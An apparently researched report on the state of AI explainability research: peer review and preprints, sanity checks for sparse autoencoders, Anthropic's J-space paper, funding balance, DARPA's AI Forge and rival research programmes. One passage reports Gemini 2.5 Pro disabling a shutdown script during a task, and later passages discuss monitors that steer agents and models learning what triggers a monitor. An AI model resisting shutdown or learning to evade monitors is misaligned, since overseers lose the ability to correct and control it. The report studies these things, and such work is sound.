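Computer scientists, unlike most scientists, publish much of their best work at conferences. Their referees judge the manuscript and have several others to read in the same few weeks. They can notice a missing baseline or a conclusion that goes beyond the results, but they rarely notice a bug in the code or a lucky choice of examples.

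Researchers often post a manuscript on arXiv around the time they submit it to a journal or conference. An arXiv paper may therefore have passed peer review, failed it or never been submitted for it. Dividing research into "peer-reviewed" and "preprint" hides these differences.

The label "journal article" is also ambiguous, because an article can appear in a journal without passing peer review. F1000Research publishes articles first and adds the referees' reports later. In May 2026 it published *Understanding the Inner Workings of Large Language Models in Medicine*, in which Fuellen, Jarchow and Põder (2026) argued that doctors can judge a model's answers better if they know how it works. They asked GPT-o1, an OpenAI model, for examples and used an AI search tool to look for supporting studies. One referee accepted the study's design and conclusions but had reservations about other points.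 The other rejected both the design and the conclusions, because the evidence came from the kind of model under study and no doctors had taken part. The article is still in the journal, marked "1 approved with reservations, 1 not approved".

The more favourable referee also told Fuellen and colleagues to mention that a model's account of its own reasoning can differ from what happens inside the model. He referred them to evidence in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which Anthropic had published on its own website.

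### Tracing one survey's preprints

Cambria and colleagues could include conference papers in their survey only through arXiv. Of the 32 papers they describe, they cite 19 as arXiv preprints, 12 as conference or workshop papers and one as a journal article.

Many of the 19 preprints were also formally published. Conmy and colleagues' method for finding circuits automatically appeared at NeurIPS in December 2023. So did Turpin and colleagues' experiment on misleading chains of thought, and Boundless DAS, which Wu and colleagues used to find a simple algorithm inside the language model Alpaca. Cambria and colleagues recorded how popular each paper's code was in January 2024, a month after that conference, so their preprint labels for these three papers were already out of date.

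At least four more of the 19 had passed some form of review by then. NeurIPS had accepted a paper by Krishna and colleagues on using explanations to improve a model's answers. ACL and EMNLP, the main conferences on language processing, had published a paper on Inseq, a software library for feature attribution, and papers on models' reasoning by Yoran and colleagues and by Gao and colleagues. Others, such as *Rethinking with Retrieval*, seem to have stayed preprints.

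Discarding everything labelled arXiv would therefore exclude at least seven reviewed papers, while keeping several that the list credits only to workshops, where review is lighter. One of these workshop papers, a well-known study of a circuit in GPT-2 small, later passed full review at ICLR.

Cambria and colleagues defend their use of preprints by saying that a fast-moving field needs access to the latest research, and they cite a 2020 study of Covid-19 preprints that supports them only in part. In that study, Oikonomidi and colleagues compared versions of studies of Covid-19 treatments and found that results or conclusions often changed between them. This is as much a reason to look for the latest version of a preprint as to include preprints at all. The comparison with medicine is also loose, because many explainability papers lack the kind of planned outcome that readers can usually follow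 from one version of a drug trial to the next.

### What conference reviewers accept

Moshkovitz and colleagues studied papers accepted at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, the three main machine learning conferences, in 2023 and 2024. They searched abstracts for words such as "explainable" and "interpretability", then used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to classify which papers were mainly about explaining models. This left 617 papers, and they used Gemini again to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each one.

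According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method and 56% claimed to test faithfulness. Only 11% formally defined what an explanation was supposed to achieve, and the same share included a user study. About 20% emphasised theory, but Moshkovitz and colleagues found that the theory mostly concerned side issues. Reviewers at the leading conferences evidently do not require a paper to define its goal before proposing a new method for reaching it.

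Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that deep learning had a clear sign of progress, because predictions became measurably more accurate, while explainability has no equivalent. This is their answer to an objection LeCun might raise, that working methods usually come before theory. It seems right about most of the period they studied, though benchmarks such as AxBench have since begun to provide one.

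The survey's percentages are less certain than they look. Gemini gave 12,340 answers (617 × 20), and the researchers checked it by answering 25 randomly chosen questions themselves. They agreed with Gemini on 22 of them (88%), but a sample that small is consistent with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 70% to 96%.

A 12% error rate has little effect on the claim that most papers propose new methods, but it can badly distort estimates of rarer features, such as user studies. If Gemini had wrongly answered "yes" 12% of the time, it would have reported user studies in 12% of the papers even if none had one. It reported 11%, so its rate of wrong "yes" answers on this question must have been below 12%, but the check was too small to show how far below.

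### Testing explanations on people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report a much lower figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. With a librarian's help, they found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in Scopus, a large database of research from many fields. A second search of titles and abstracts picked out 253 that seemed to mention human testing. The researchers read those and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had tested an explanation method on people.

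That second search missed a lot. It looked for a word such as "human" or "user" closely followed by a word such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation" or "interview", but not "study". An abstract containing the phrase "a user study with 40 radiologists" would not have matched. Nobody read the other 18,001 papers, so the 0.7% is a minimum, and the paper's title is stronger than its evidence. Suh and colleagues allow for a faulty search, pointing out that even ten times as many human studies would be only 7% of the papers.

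The missing keywords probably do not explain the whole difference from 11%. If 11% of the 18,254 papers had tested their explanations on people, the search would have missed about 15 in 16 of those papers. The Scopus papers also come from a much wider range of venues than three selective conferences, and many presumably apply an existing method to a new dataset without claiming to improve the method.

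An earlier review by Nauta and colleagues, which Suh and colleagues cite, covered 300 papers from leading AI conferences and found that one in five tested explanations on users and a third offered only anecdotal evidence. The share with user tests may have fallen since then because more papers now study a network's internals. In the 617-paper survey, 31% of papers were about concept-based explanations, including sparse autoencoders, and 19% were about mechanistic interpretability.

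A user study would be the wrong test for many of those papers. To test a claim that a circuit produces the answer "Austin", researchers need to disable the circuit and see whether the answer changes, rather than ask people whether the diagram is clear. Suh and colleagues make a similar exception for explanations that scientists use to make discoveries, and Moshkovitz and colleagues mainly criticize methods that are presented as helping people. A low share of user studies is a serious failing only among papers that present their methods that way.

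A paper that includes a user study can still provide weak evidence. Of the 128 papers that tested explanations on people, 13 did not report how many people took part. Some relied on two or three experts, and many recruited students to stand in for doctors or pilots. Others asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with an obviously bad alternative, which does not show whether anyone made better decisions.

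### Scores that random networks can match

Some of the most useful checks on explainability methods test whether the results change when there is nothing to find. Heap and colleagues ran such a check on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They used Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and made copies with random numbers in place of the trained parameters. A random copy has learned nothing from text, so its features should not represent anything learned.

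Researchers fitted autoencoders to trained language models and to copies with random weights. They had a language model label 100 features from each autoencoder, then scored the labels by how well they predicted which words activated the features. In many settings, particularly with larger networks, labels from the random copies scored about as well as labels from the trained networks.

The features from the random copies reflected real information, because a random network still passes along which words are in a text. These features tended to respond to one particular word. In the trained networks, features in later layers were less tied to single words, which suggests more abstract concepts. The usual scores do not measure this difference, so a good score for the Texas label on Neuronpedia would show that the label fits the feature, but not that the network had learned anything about Texas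 beyond the word itself.

Anthropic's researchers had already compared a trained network with a random one in 2023, in an unreviewed publication on their own website, and the scores for the two differed. But their network had only one layer, and the difference shrank in the larger models that Heap and colleagues tested. The publication included the right control, but assuming that its result held for larger models would have been a mistake.

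*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four types of autoencoder on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, so it could count how many each type recovered. In the simplest version of the test, three types rebuilt about 67% of the variation in the data, which researchers would normally consider fairly good, but one of those three recovered only 3 features. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the 3,200. When some features were much rarer than others, as they are in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the other three between 7% and 9%.

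They also tested partly random autoencoders on real language models. The labels given to these autoencoders' features fitted almost as well as those for fully trained autoencoders (0.87 against 0.90), and the partly random versions did about as well at making precise edits to a model's output (0.73 against 0.72). A successful edit is therefore evidence that a direction in the network affects the output, but not that the direction is a unit in the network's own computation.

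"Random" is a slightly misleading word for one of these baselines. Korznikov and colleagues let each feature's direction move during training as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). That allows a turn of about 37 degrees, so a direction that began at a right angle to a useful one could reach a similarity of 0.6 with it. This baseline could therefore learn quite a lot, and it was the one whose labels matched those of the ordinary autoencoder. The results are still a good reason to distrust the scores, but a weaker reason to think that trained autoencoders find nothing real.

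Both papers first appeared as preprints, so someone who read only reviewed work would have learned of these problems late. Preprints also change. Heap and colleagues first called theirs *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, then changed the title to make a narrower claim about the scores.

### Too many papers to check

Two of the main machine learning conferences accepted nearly 12,000 papers in 2026. If they accepted a quarter of submissions and each submission got three reviews, reviewers wrote about 144,000 reviews. NeurIPS received more than 21,000 submissions in 2025.

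Some reviewers have used language models to write their reviews. Pangram Labs, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, estimated that about a fifth of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were entirely AI-written. Such detectors make mistakes, and the company benefits from publicity about the problem, but half that rate would still mean thousands of reviews. A language model can spot a missing baseline, perhaps better than a tired referee, but authors and editors may wrongly believe that an expert has assessed the paper.

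arXiv faces a similar flood with fewer defences. On 31 October 2025, in *Attention Authors* (2025), it announced that its computer science section would take review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had accepted them through peer review. HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications* quotes arXiv's explanation that language models had made papers "fast and easy to write", especially those without new research results. Authors must now supply proof of acceptance, and The Decoder reported that arXiv will probably reject papers that arrive without it.

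Papers of the kind that moderators struggle with are easy to find elsewhere. Preprints.org posted *Exploring Explainability in Large Language Models* (2025) a day after submission, with a notice that it was not peer-reviewed. The paper has question marks in place of some citations, and it cites a book chapter on transport policy for self-driving vehicles for a sentence about explainable AI in language models.

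arXiv's rule would also have delayed some good work. Moshkovitz and colleagues count Doshi-Velez and Kim's 2017 paper as a position paper, and Suh and colleagues still use the definition of interpretability from its arXiv version. They put Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, in the same category. That preprint brought together researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Harvard, MIT and many other places, and under the new rule it would have had to wait for a journal or conference.

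arXiv's rule against unreviewed surveys and position papers seems acceptable, because it doesn't affect papers that report new experiments, and authors can post the others elsewhere. The Stanford Digital Repository, for example, has invited Stanford researchers to deposit papers that arXiv no longer takes without review. But anyone who repeats Cambria and colleagues' search in a few years will probably find fewer surveys and position papers on arXiv, even if researchers write as many as before.

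### Checking a claim about a closed model

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper about Claude that Anthropic announced on 6 July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) borrowed an idea from neuroscience. Global workspace theory holds that conscious thought depends on a small shared store of information that many brain processes can use.

Gurnee and colleagues built a tool called the Jacobian lens to look for something similar in Claude. For each layer of the network, it measures how a change in internal activity would affect the words the model eventually writes, averaged over many texts. This links words to directions in the network's internal activity. Only a few of these directions are strongly active at any moment, and the researchers used the name "J-space" for the patterns that such small combinations can form.

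When the researchers replaced France with China in the J-space, the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency all changed. When they stopped Claude from using the J-space, it still chatted normally but, in Anthropic's words, "lost its higher-order cognitive functions".

No journal or conference had reviewed the paper, but Anthropic had invited outsiders to comment on it, including two neuroscientists, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they say they exchanged questions with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic in May and June, while the paper was still changing, partly in response to their questions. They marked the passages about findings made after their first draft. Gurnee and colleagues reported that the J-space typically held about 25 concepts at once. According to Zvi in *No Space Like J-Space*, Dehaene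 put the number of distinct concepts at perhaps six, because many overlap.

This did much of what good peer review does, and in one respect it was better, because readers can see who the critics are and what they said. But Anthropic chose the critics, and they could not block publication.

The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* was much harsher. It predicted that the paper would probably never be peer reviewed, complained that it was too big for any commentator to check quickly, and called the J-space an unfalsifiable measure of consciousness. The complaint about size is fair, because most readers will form an opinion before anyone can examine all the experiments. The charge of unfalsifiability has some merit against claims about consciousness, but it does not apply to the claim that replacing France with China changes four answers at once, which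 an experiment could easily contradict.

Outsiders have begun running such experiments on models whose weights are public. Anthropic says the commentary by Neel Nanda, who works for a competitor, includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on another open model. These are better checks than a referee's opinion of the manuscript because someone reran the method.

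A successful replication on an open model makes it more likely that the method works in general, but Claude could differ from that model. A failed replication might only mean that the open model was too small. To confirm the results for Claude itself, someone outside Anthropic would need access to Claude's internals. NeurIPS referees would not have that access, so submitting the paper there would not be enough. Assessors with the kind of access OpenAI has agreed to give Goodfire could confirm the results, provided they are free to publish what they find.

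Claims about a closed model's behaviour are much easier to check. Turpin and colleagues reordered multiple-choice options to push the model towards particular answers, and found that its chain of thought did not mention this influence. Anyone who can send prompts to the model can repeat the experiment until the company withdraws the tested version.

### What to ask of a source

- Is this the latest version, and have the title, numbers or main claim changed since the first?
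- Who examined the work before publication, and could they have refused it?
- Did the researchers compare their method with a simple baseline, and with a random or untrained network?
- Has anyone without a stake in the result repeated it, and on the same model?
- If the method is supposed to help people, did the researchers test it on the people it is meant for, and did those people make better decisions?
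- If the source gives a percentage of papers, which ones could its search words have missed?

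## What a balanced research programme would require

Better checks on papers would make explainability research more reliable, but would not settle how much of it there should be. "Balance" between explainability and capability research could mean equal funding, equal esteem, equal pace, or a condition that capability research must meet. Each would produce a very different programme.

Equal funding for explainability and capability research would be easy to check but hard to defend. Arb Research roughly estimates that only a few hundred people work on the internals of language models. An explainability fund as large as one big developer's training budget would run out of good projects with much of its money unspent.

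Equal esteem would require much less. Orgad and colleagues observe that conferences may accept an explainability paper for its new method alone, while reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". Moshkovitz and colleagues want reviewers to treat a well-defined problem or a good evaluation as a contribution in its own right. These changes would affect what researchers work on but have little influence on whether a company releases a model.

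Equal pace between explainability and capability research would not be enough for Amodei, although it sounds closest to what he wants when he describes a race. Suppose researchers can explain a tenth of what a model does, and the model's abilities and their understanding both double every year. After a year they will still be able to explain only a tenth, and the unexplained part will have doubled. Enforcing equal pace would also require measuring progress in both, which is much harder for explainability than for capability.

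Under the fourth meaning, developers may build or deploy stronger models only if they can explain them to a stated standard. Developers spend whatever it takes to meet the standard rather than a budget set in advance. That may be very little for a spelling checker and a great deal for an agent that runs a company's computer systems.

### A model of the budget

A small model, meant only as an illustration, shows why equal value does not imply equal budgets. Suppose a funder divides a fixed budget between capability effort *c* and explainability effort *e*, and the total value is

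*V* = *a*√*c* + *b*√*e*,

where *a* and *b* measure how much good each kind of work does. The square roots mean diminishing returns, so four times the effort produces twice the value. The split is best when the last dollar does as much good in one field as in the other:

*a* / (2√*c*) = *b* / (2√*e*), which gives *e*/*c* = *b*²/*a*².

Explainability's best share of the budget is therefore *b*²/(*a*² + *b*²), which is 50% when *b* = *a* but only 20% when *b* = *a*/2. In the second case, the funder spends four times as much on capability research but values the next dollar spent on either equally. A share of one third would suit someone who puts *b* at about 71% of *a*, and a share of 1% someone who puts it at about 10%.

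These percentages depend on the shape of the curves. With logarithms in place of square roots, the best share is *b*/(*a* + *b*), so *b* = *a*/2 gives a third instead of 20%. Nobody has measured which curve is closer to the truth, so a funder can't use the model to find the right share. In the square-root version, a poor split also loses little value. When *b* = *a*/2, splitting the money equally produces about 5% less value than the best split, and spending 1% on explainability produces about 7% less.

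A poor split of the budget loses little value in the model because a gain in one field can make up for a loss in the other. A condition for deployment would prevent this. Suppose a developer may deploy a model only if *e* is at least half of *c*. At least a third of the budget must then go to explainability, whatever *a* and *b* are. Even a developer who sees no value in explanation itself (*b* = 0) should spend a third on it, because otherwise the capability research produces nothing the developer can sell. For a developer who would have spent 20%, spending a third lowers the total value by only about 1%.

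Once explainability is a requirement, its share of funding depends on how hard the requirement is to meet. If developers could not meet it in time however much they spent, as the dates Amodei gave in 2025 for a reliable scan suggest, they would have to wait or persuade regulators to accept a weaker one.

### A third of research budgets

The best-known budget proposal is in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), published in *Science* in 2024. The paper calls on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. It describes this as comparable to their spending on capabilities, although a third for safety could leave twice as much for everything else.

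The money would cover nine areas, including interpretability, honesty, reliable behaviour in new situations, tests for dangerous capabilities and defences against misuse. If it were split equally, interpretability would receive a little under 4% of the whole budget. The proposal is therefore a strong demand for safety research as a whole but a fairly modest one for explainability.

Unlike a fixed sum, a share of the research budget grows with the company. Bengio and colleagues wrote that investment in training the strongest models was tripling every year. If a company's whole research budget grew that fast, a fixed sum equal to a third of it in one year would be a ninth the next. The disadvantage of a share is that someone must decide what counts as safety. A company could get much closer to a third by relabelling as safety the training it would do anyway to make its chatbot polite and obedient.

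Companies do not seem to have come close to spending a third of the budget on safety. Arb Research estimated that safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at the large American developers it covered. Staff numbers are an imperfect guide to spending because a small team can use a lot of computing power, but these teams would need an enormous amount to reach a third.

### The US AI Action Plan and what followed

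America's AI Action Plan, which the US government published in July 2025, directed DARPA to lead a programme on AI interpretability, control and robustness with the National Science Foundation and CAISI, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The reason given in the plan, as quoted by Breaking Defense, was that technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. According to IAPS, a policy institute, the plan also included this research in the government's forthcoming AI research strategy.

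DARPA named the programme AI Forge. In January 2026 it held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. The resulting guide for universities, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), sets out five interpretability challenges:

- Find the internal mechanisms that cause a model's decisions, and predict how they will behave under stress.
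- Explain failures that build up over many steps, without access to the model's internals.
- Automate explanation without producing fluent but false accounts.
- Trace how agents form goals, make plans, use tools and update their memory.
- Evaluate AI systems that do science beyond the level of human experts.

The second and fourth challenges fit the incidents of 2026 well, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face used a long series of actions. The fifth is mostly about checking scientific results, so some of the money for interpretability may not go to explaining models.

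Progress has been slow. In June 2026, DARPA asked universities to describe what they could contribute. Its notice, *AI Forge Program* (2026), anticipated several projects a year, each lasting up to a year and costing from $750,000 to $3 million or more. DARPA received nearly 130 responses, according to the programme's web page, *AI Forge*. In August, GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* listed the next steps as a call for abstracts and a first "Pitch Day". More than a year after the plan, the government had apparently not yet paid any researchers through the programme.

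AI Forge will probably be small even when it is running. Five awards of $3 million would total $15 million a year, which would be split among interpretability, control and robustness. By comparison, ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* describes a single round of grants for applying AI to science, worth about $13 million per project. Those projects may run for longer, so the comparison is rough.

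Governments could also encourage explainability through what they buy. The Federation of American Scientists has argued that the US federal government should favour interpretable AI when it buys systems, especially for high-stakes uses. This would make explainability a condition of sale to one very large customer. It would work best for narrow tasks where interpretable models already perform well. For general language models, officials would first have to define "interpretable"; otherwise, suppliers would attach a chain of thought and claim to qualify.

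### Four programmes for the field

A balanced programme would also have to decide which explainability research to fund. In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind set out a pragmatic approach that no longer aims mainly at a complete account of how a network works. A project begins with a problem that matters for the safety of very powerful AI. The researchers then choose a proxy task, something they can measure on today's models that would show progress on that problem. They try simple methods first, including prompting and reading the chain of thought. Researchers can still explore out of curiosity, but for a limited time, after which they should show that their findings help with some task. The team tries to find out within two weeks whether an idea is working.

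In one project, researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before it finished them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like an attempt to preserve itself. The researchers read its chain of thought and found that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they told it that the shutdown came first, it always complied. They had planned to use more complicated methods only if simple ones failed, so they stopped there.

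A proxy task can mislead researchers if they optimise for it too hard. Nanda's team gives the example of a lie detector that scores well by catching models that openly plan to lie, but misses strategic deception. The programme may also be unfair to slow research. Studying a model's internals usually takes longer than writing a prompt, so if it must beat prompting on every task, researchers will keep the methods that raise a score soonest, whether or not those methods help explain how models work.

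David Bau, who runs a research laboratory in the field, argued for curiosity in his reply to Nanda, *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025). He compared the pragmatic programme to the spectacle trade in Venice around 1600, which had turned fine glass into something very useful. In 1609 Galileo heard about a Dutch spyglass and built a better one. He showed the Venetian Senate that it revealed ships hours before they were visible to the naked eye, and the senators doubled his salary. Then he pointed it at the sky, for no practical reason, and discovered the moons of Jupiter.

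Bau divides interpretability research into three kinds. The first tries to detect models whose outputs differ from what they represent internally, the second helps people learn from AI, and the third investigates what thinking is. He considers the second the most important and says researchers do too little of it, but his talk defended the third, on the grounds that language models give scientists a second example of intelligence that they can take apart.

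Galileo's work supports a mixed programme better than it supports research driven purely by curiosity. He used lenses from a trade that served practical needs. A reader also objected that Galileo was pursuing one of the great questions of his time, and Bau agreed and revised the text. Galileo heard of the spyglass in June 1609 and sketched the moon that same year, so he would have had a good chance of meeting Nanda's time limits. Discoveries that took decades to become useful are a harder problem for Nanda, though people remember those and forget the curiosity-driven projects that led nowhere.

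The third programme judges research by whether it is actionable. Orgad and colleagues grade it on how precisely the researchers describe an action and how well they have tested it. A paper that ends by saying its findings could inform safety research is at the bottom of both scales, while a tested method for editing a fact stored in a model is near the top. They also want researchers to say who should act. A radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant signs, and a developer looking for a fault needs to know something more specific than that two layers interact.

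Moshkovitz and colleagues would put foundations first, because they think researchers have been inventing methods before deciding what explanations are for. Their example of a well-defined goal is the counterfactual explanation, which identifies the smallest feasible change to the input that would have changed the output. A bank might tell a rejected applicant that it would have approved her loan if she had earned $3,000 more. Telling her that it would have approved the loan if she were ten years younger might be just as faithful to the model, but she could not act on it. Researchers therefore have to specify which changes count as feasible before they can test whether a method works.

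### Where the programmes conflict

The sharpest conflict is over where to start. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that foundational work may take years, while Nanda's team looks for signs of success within weeks. If very powerful AI is as close as Amodei thinks, some foundations could arrive too late. But earlier work by Nanda's team on sparse autoencoders also supports the case for foundations, because it began without a practical measure of success. Nanda's proxy tasks address this problem quickly, since choosing one forces researchers to define success, at least for that project.

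Nanda and Bau disagree more about what the next researcher should do than about the field as a whole. Nanda's team wants some people to follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do because they enjoy it. But most of the 617 conference papers in the survey proposed a new method, which suggests that the field may have too many methods rather than too much curiosity about how models work. Moshkovitz and colleagues could support much of what Bau wants, because they exempt purely scientific research on model internals from their criticism.

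The programmes also differ on what counts as useful. Orgad and colleagues count a more capable model as a success for interpretability, while Nanda's team judges its work by whether it helps very powerful AI turn out well. A method that halved the cost of training would be an excellent result by the first standard but possibly harmful by the second. Better evaluation won't settle which standard to use, so a funder has to choose between them.

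There are other options besides these four. Barez and colleagues list six orientations within mechanistic interpretability alone, including the pursuit of complete understanding and research on models that interpret themselves. Under the square-root model, the first dollars spent on any branch do more good than later ones on the same branch, which is a reason to keep funding several.

Funders could judge each project by what it claims to do. A tool for doctors should improve doctors' decisions, a fault detector should beat simpler detectors, and a study of how a model represents meaning should make predictions that could turn out to be wrong. Most of the money should probably go to the first two kinds of project while companies are deploying models so quickly. Curiosity-driven research would then need a protected share, since it will usually lose when it competes directly with projects that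 have an immediate use.

### Baselines, user studies and replication

Tests against baselines are the cheapest improvement, and researchers and conference reviewers could introduce them without anyone's permission. AxBench and AuditBench already supply tasks and comparisons. Nanda's team recommends spending a few days on prompting, steering and probes before trying anything more elaborate. Even if a researcher costs $1 million a year, including computing, five working days come to about $20,000. The greater risk is to researchers' careers, because many new methods will perform worse than the baselines, so reviewers would also have to accept papers that report such results from fair tests.

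Studies with users need more organisation. Earlier, a made-up doctor decided correctly in 82% of cases without explanations and 88% with helpful ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group in a trial needs about

*n* = 7.84 × (0.82 × 0.18 + 0.88 × 0.12) / 0.06² ≈ 550 decisions.

If each decision takes five minutes and doctors cost $200 an hour, the 1,100 decisions in the two groups would cost about $18,000 in doctors' time. A real trial would also need staff to run it, and more decisions, because decisions by the same doctor tend to be alike.

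Actual grants are of a similar size. *$515K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-led Coalition* (Ventsias, 2026) describes five awards of $40,000 to $160,000 from TRAILS, a consortium of four American universities. One project will study whether explanations tailored to people's worldviews rebuild trust after an AI failure better than technical detail does. Funders should pay for trials that measure decisions as well as trust, and hospitals and banks would have to let their own staff take part.

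Human trials are too expensive to repeat for every new explanation method. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest testing whether an automatic score predicts how well people perform a particular task with an explanation. If it does, researchers can use the score to screen later methods for that task and run human trials only on the most promising ones.

Replication mostly needs funders to pay for it and conferences to publish it. Outsiders have already rebuilt the model from Anthropic's auditing game, and Barez and colleagues have released code notebooks that reproduce key findings from many of the methods they survey. A funder that reserved 5% of each grant for independent replication would set aside $37,500 from the smallest AI Forge award and $150,000 from a $3 million one. That would pay to check a central experiment on an open model, but probably not to repeat a large training run.

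### Access to frontier models, and open alternatives

Outsiders can study the strongest models only if the developers grant access or governments compel them to. Bengio and colleagues want regulators to require this access from the start of a model's development, so that auditors can work on site, examine the model's internals and fine-tune it. So far access depends on agreements, such as those OpenAI signed with four assessors in November 2026. AI Forge should eventually help universities, because DARPA intends to provide frontier models and the computing power to study them. However, DARPA expects to limit the key researchers to US citizens and permanent residents.

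Developers have not published what such access costs. Computing is part of the cost, but security may matter more, because anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. A developer can reduce that risk by letting researchers send experiments to its own computers and receive only the measurements. This arrangement takes staff time and slows the researchers down, but it would be enough for many tests of features and probes. The agreement should also let researchers publish unfavourable results, after a short delay if a finding would help attackers.

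Open models remain necessary because most researchers will never get that kind of access. Companies and publicly funded laboratories would have to release the weights, and ideally also the training data and checkpoints. Saving checkpoints is cheap. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes, so a thousand checkpoints take up 16 terabytes and cost roughly $320 a month to store at 2 cents per gigabyte. Repeating the whole training run from several random starting points, as Saphra would like, costs far more.

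Developers can't take back an open model once people have downloaded it, which is a good reason not to release the most dangerous models. Researchers can still use smaller models to develop explainability methods and expose bad methods, as they did with the tests on random networks.

Researchers also need tools they can use without years of training. Orgad and colleagues note that outsiders to the field often lack the expertise to use its specialised software. DARPA prefers that AI Forge projects share their results under open-source licences, which should help. Longer projects that build new systems cost more. *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation* (Ventsias, 2026) describes a five-year project to combine machine learning with explicit rules, with $7.5 million shared among five universities. That project will also produce open-source software.

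### Rules for training and release

Developers are responsible for keeping explanation signals out of training. OpenAI already has a policy of doing this for chains of thought, but its accidental violations show that a policy alone is not enough. Developers would have to give up some short-term improvement, pay for software that enforces the separation, and let outside assessors verify from the training records that it was maintained.

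Signals can also get into training indirectly. DARPA wants systems that detect when an agent is going wrong and correct it while it works, for example by steering its internal activity or taking away a tool. If a developer later trains a model on records of these corrected runs, the model may learn what sets off the monitor. Developers should therefore mark any record that a monitor has altered and normally exclude it from training. DARPA also wants researchers to develop verifiable histories of each system's data, code and updates, which would make this rule much easier to check.

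When developers release a model, they should state what they understood about it. Anthropic's system cards already report some audits of model internals, and OpenAI has proposed guidelines for safety documentation during training. A useful statement would cover which behaviours researchers traced to internal causes, how often their methods caught deliberately planted faults, what they could not explain, and which result would have stopped the release. The developer's own staff could write most of this from work they have already done. Reporting becomes expensive when it reveals a problem that forces the company to delay a product.

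Bengio and colleagues propose using safety cases, a legal form that already exists in aviation and medical devices. In a safety case, the developer makes specific claims about a system's risks, gives evidence for them and describes how it will limit the risks. Governments decide how much risk is acceptable, have experts examine the case, and hold the developer liable if its claims are false.

A regulator could require developers to disclose how much of their safety case depends on understanding the model's internals, and what evidence they would have left if that understanding were wrong. This would partly answer Amodei's objection that interpretability methods are too immature for a law to specify, because the regulator would not have to choose a method or set a pass mark for it.
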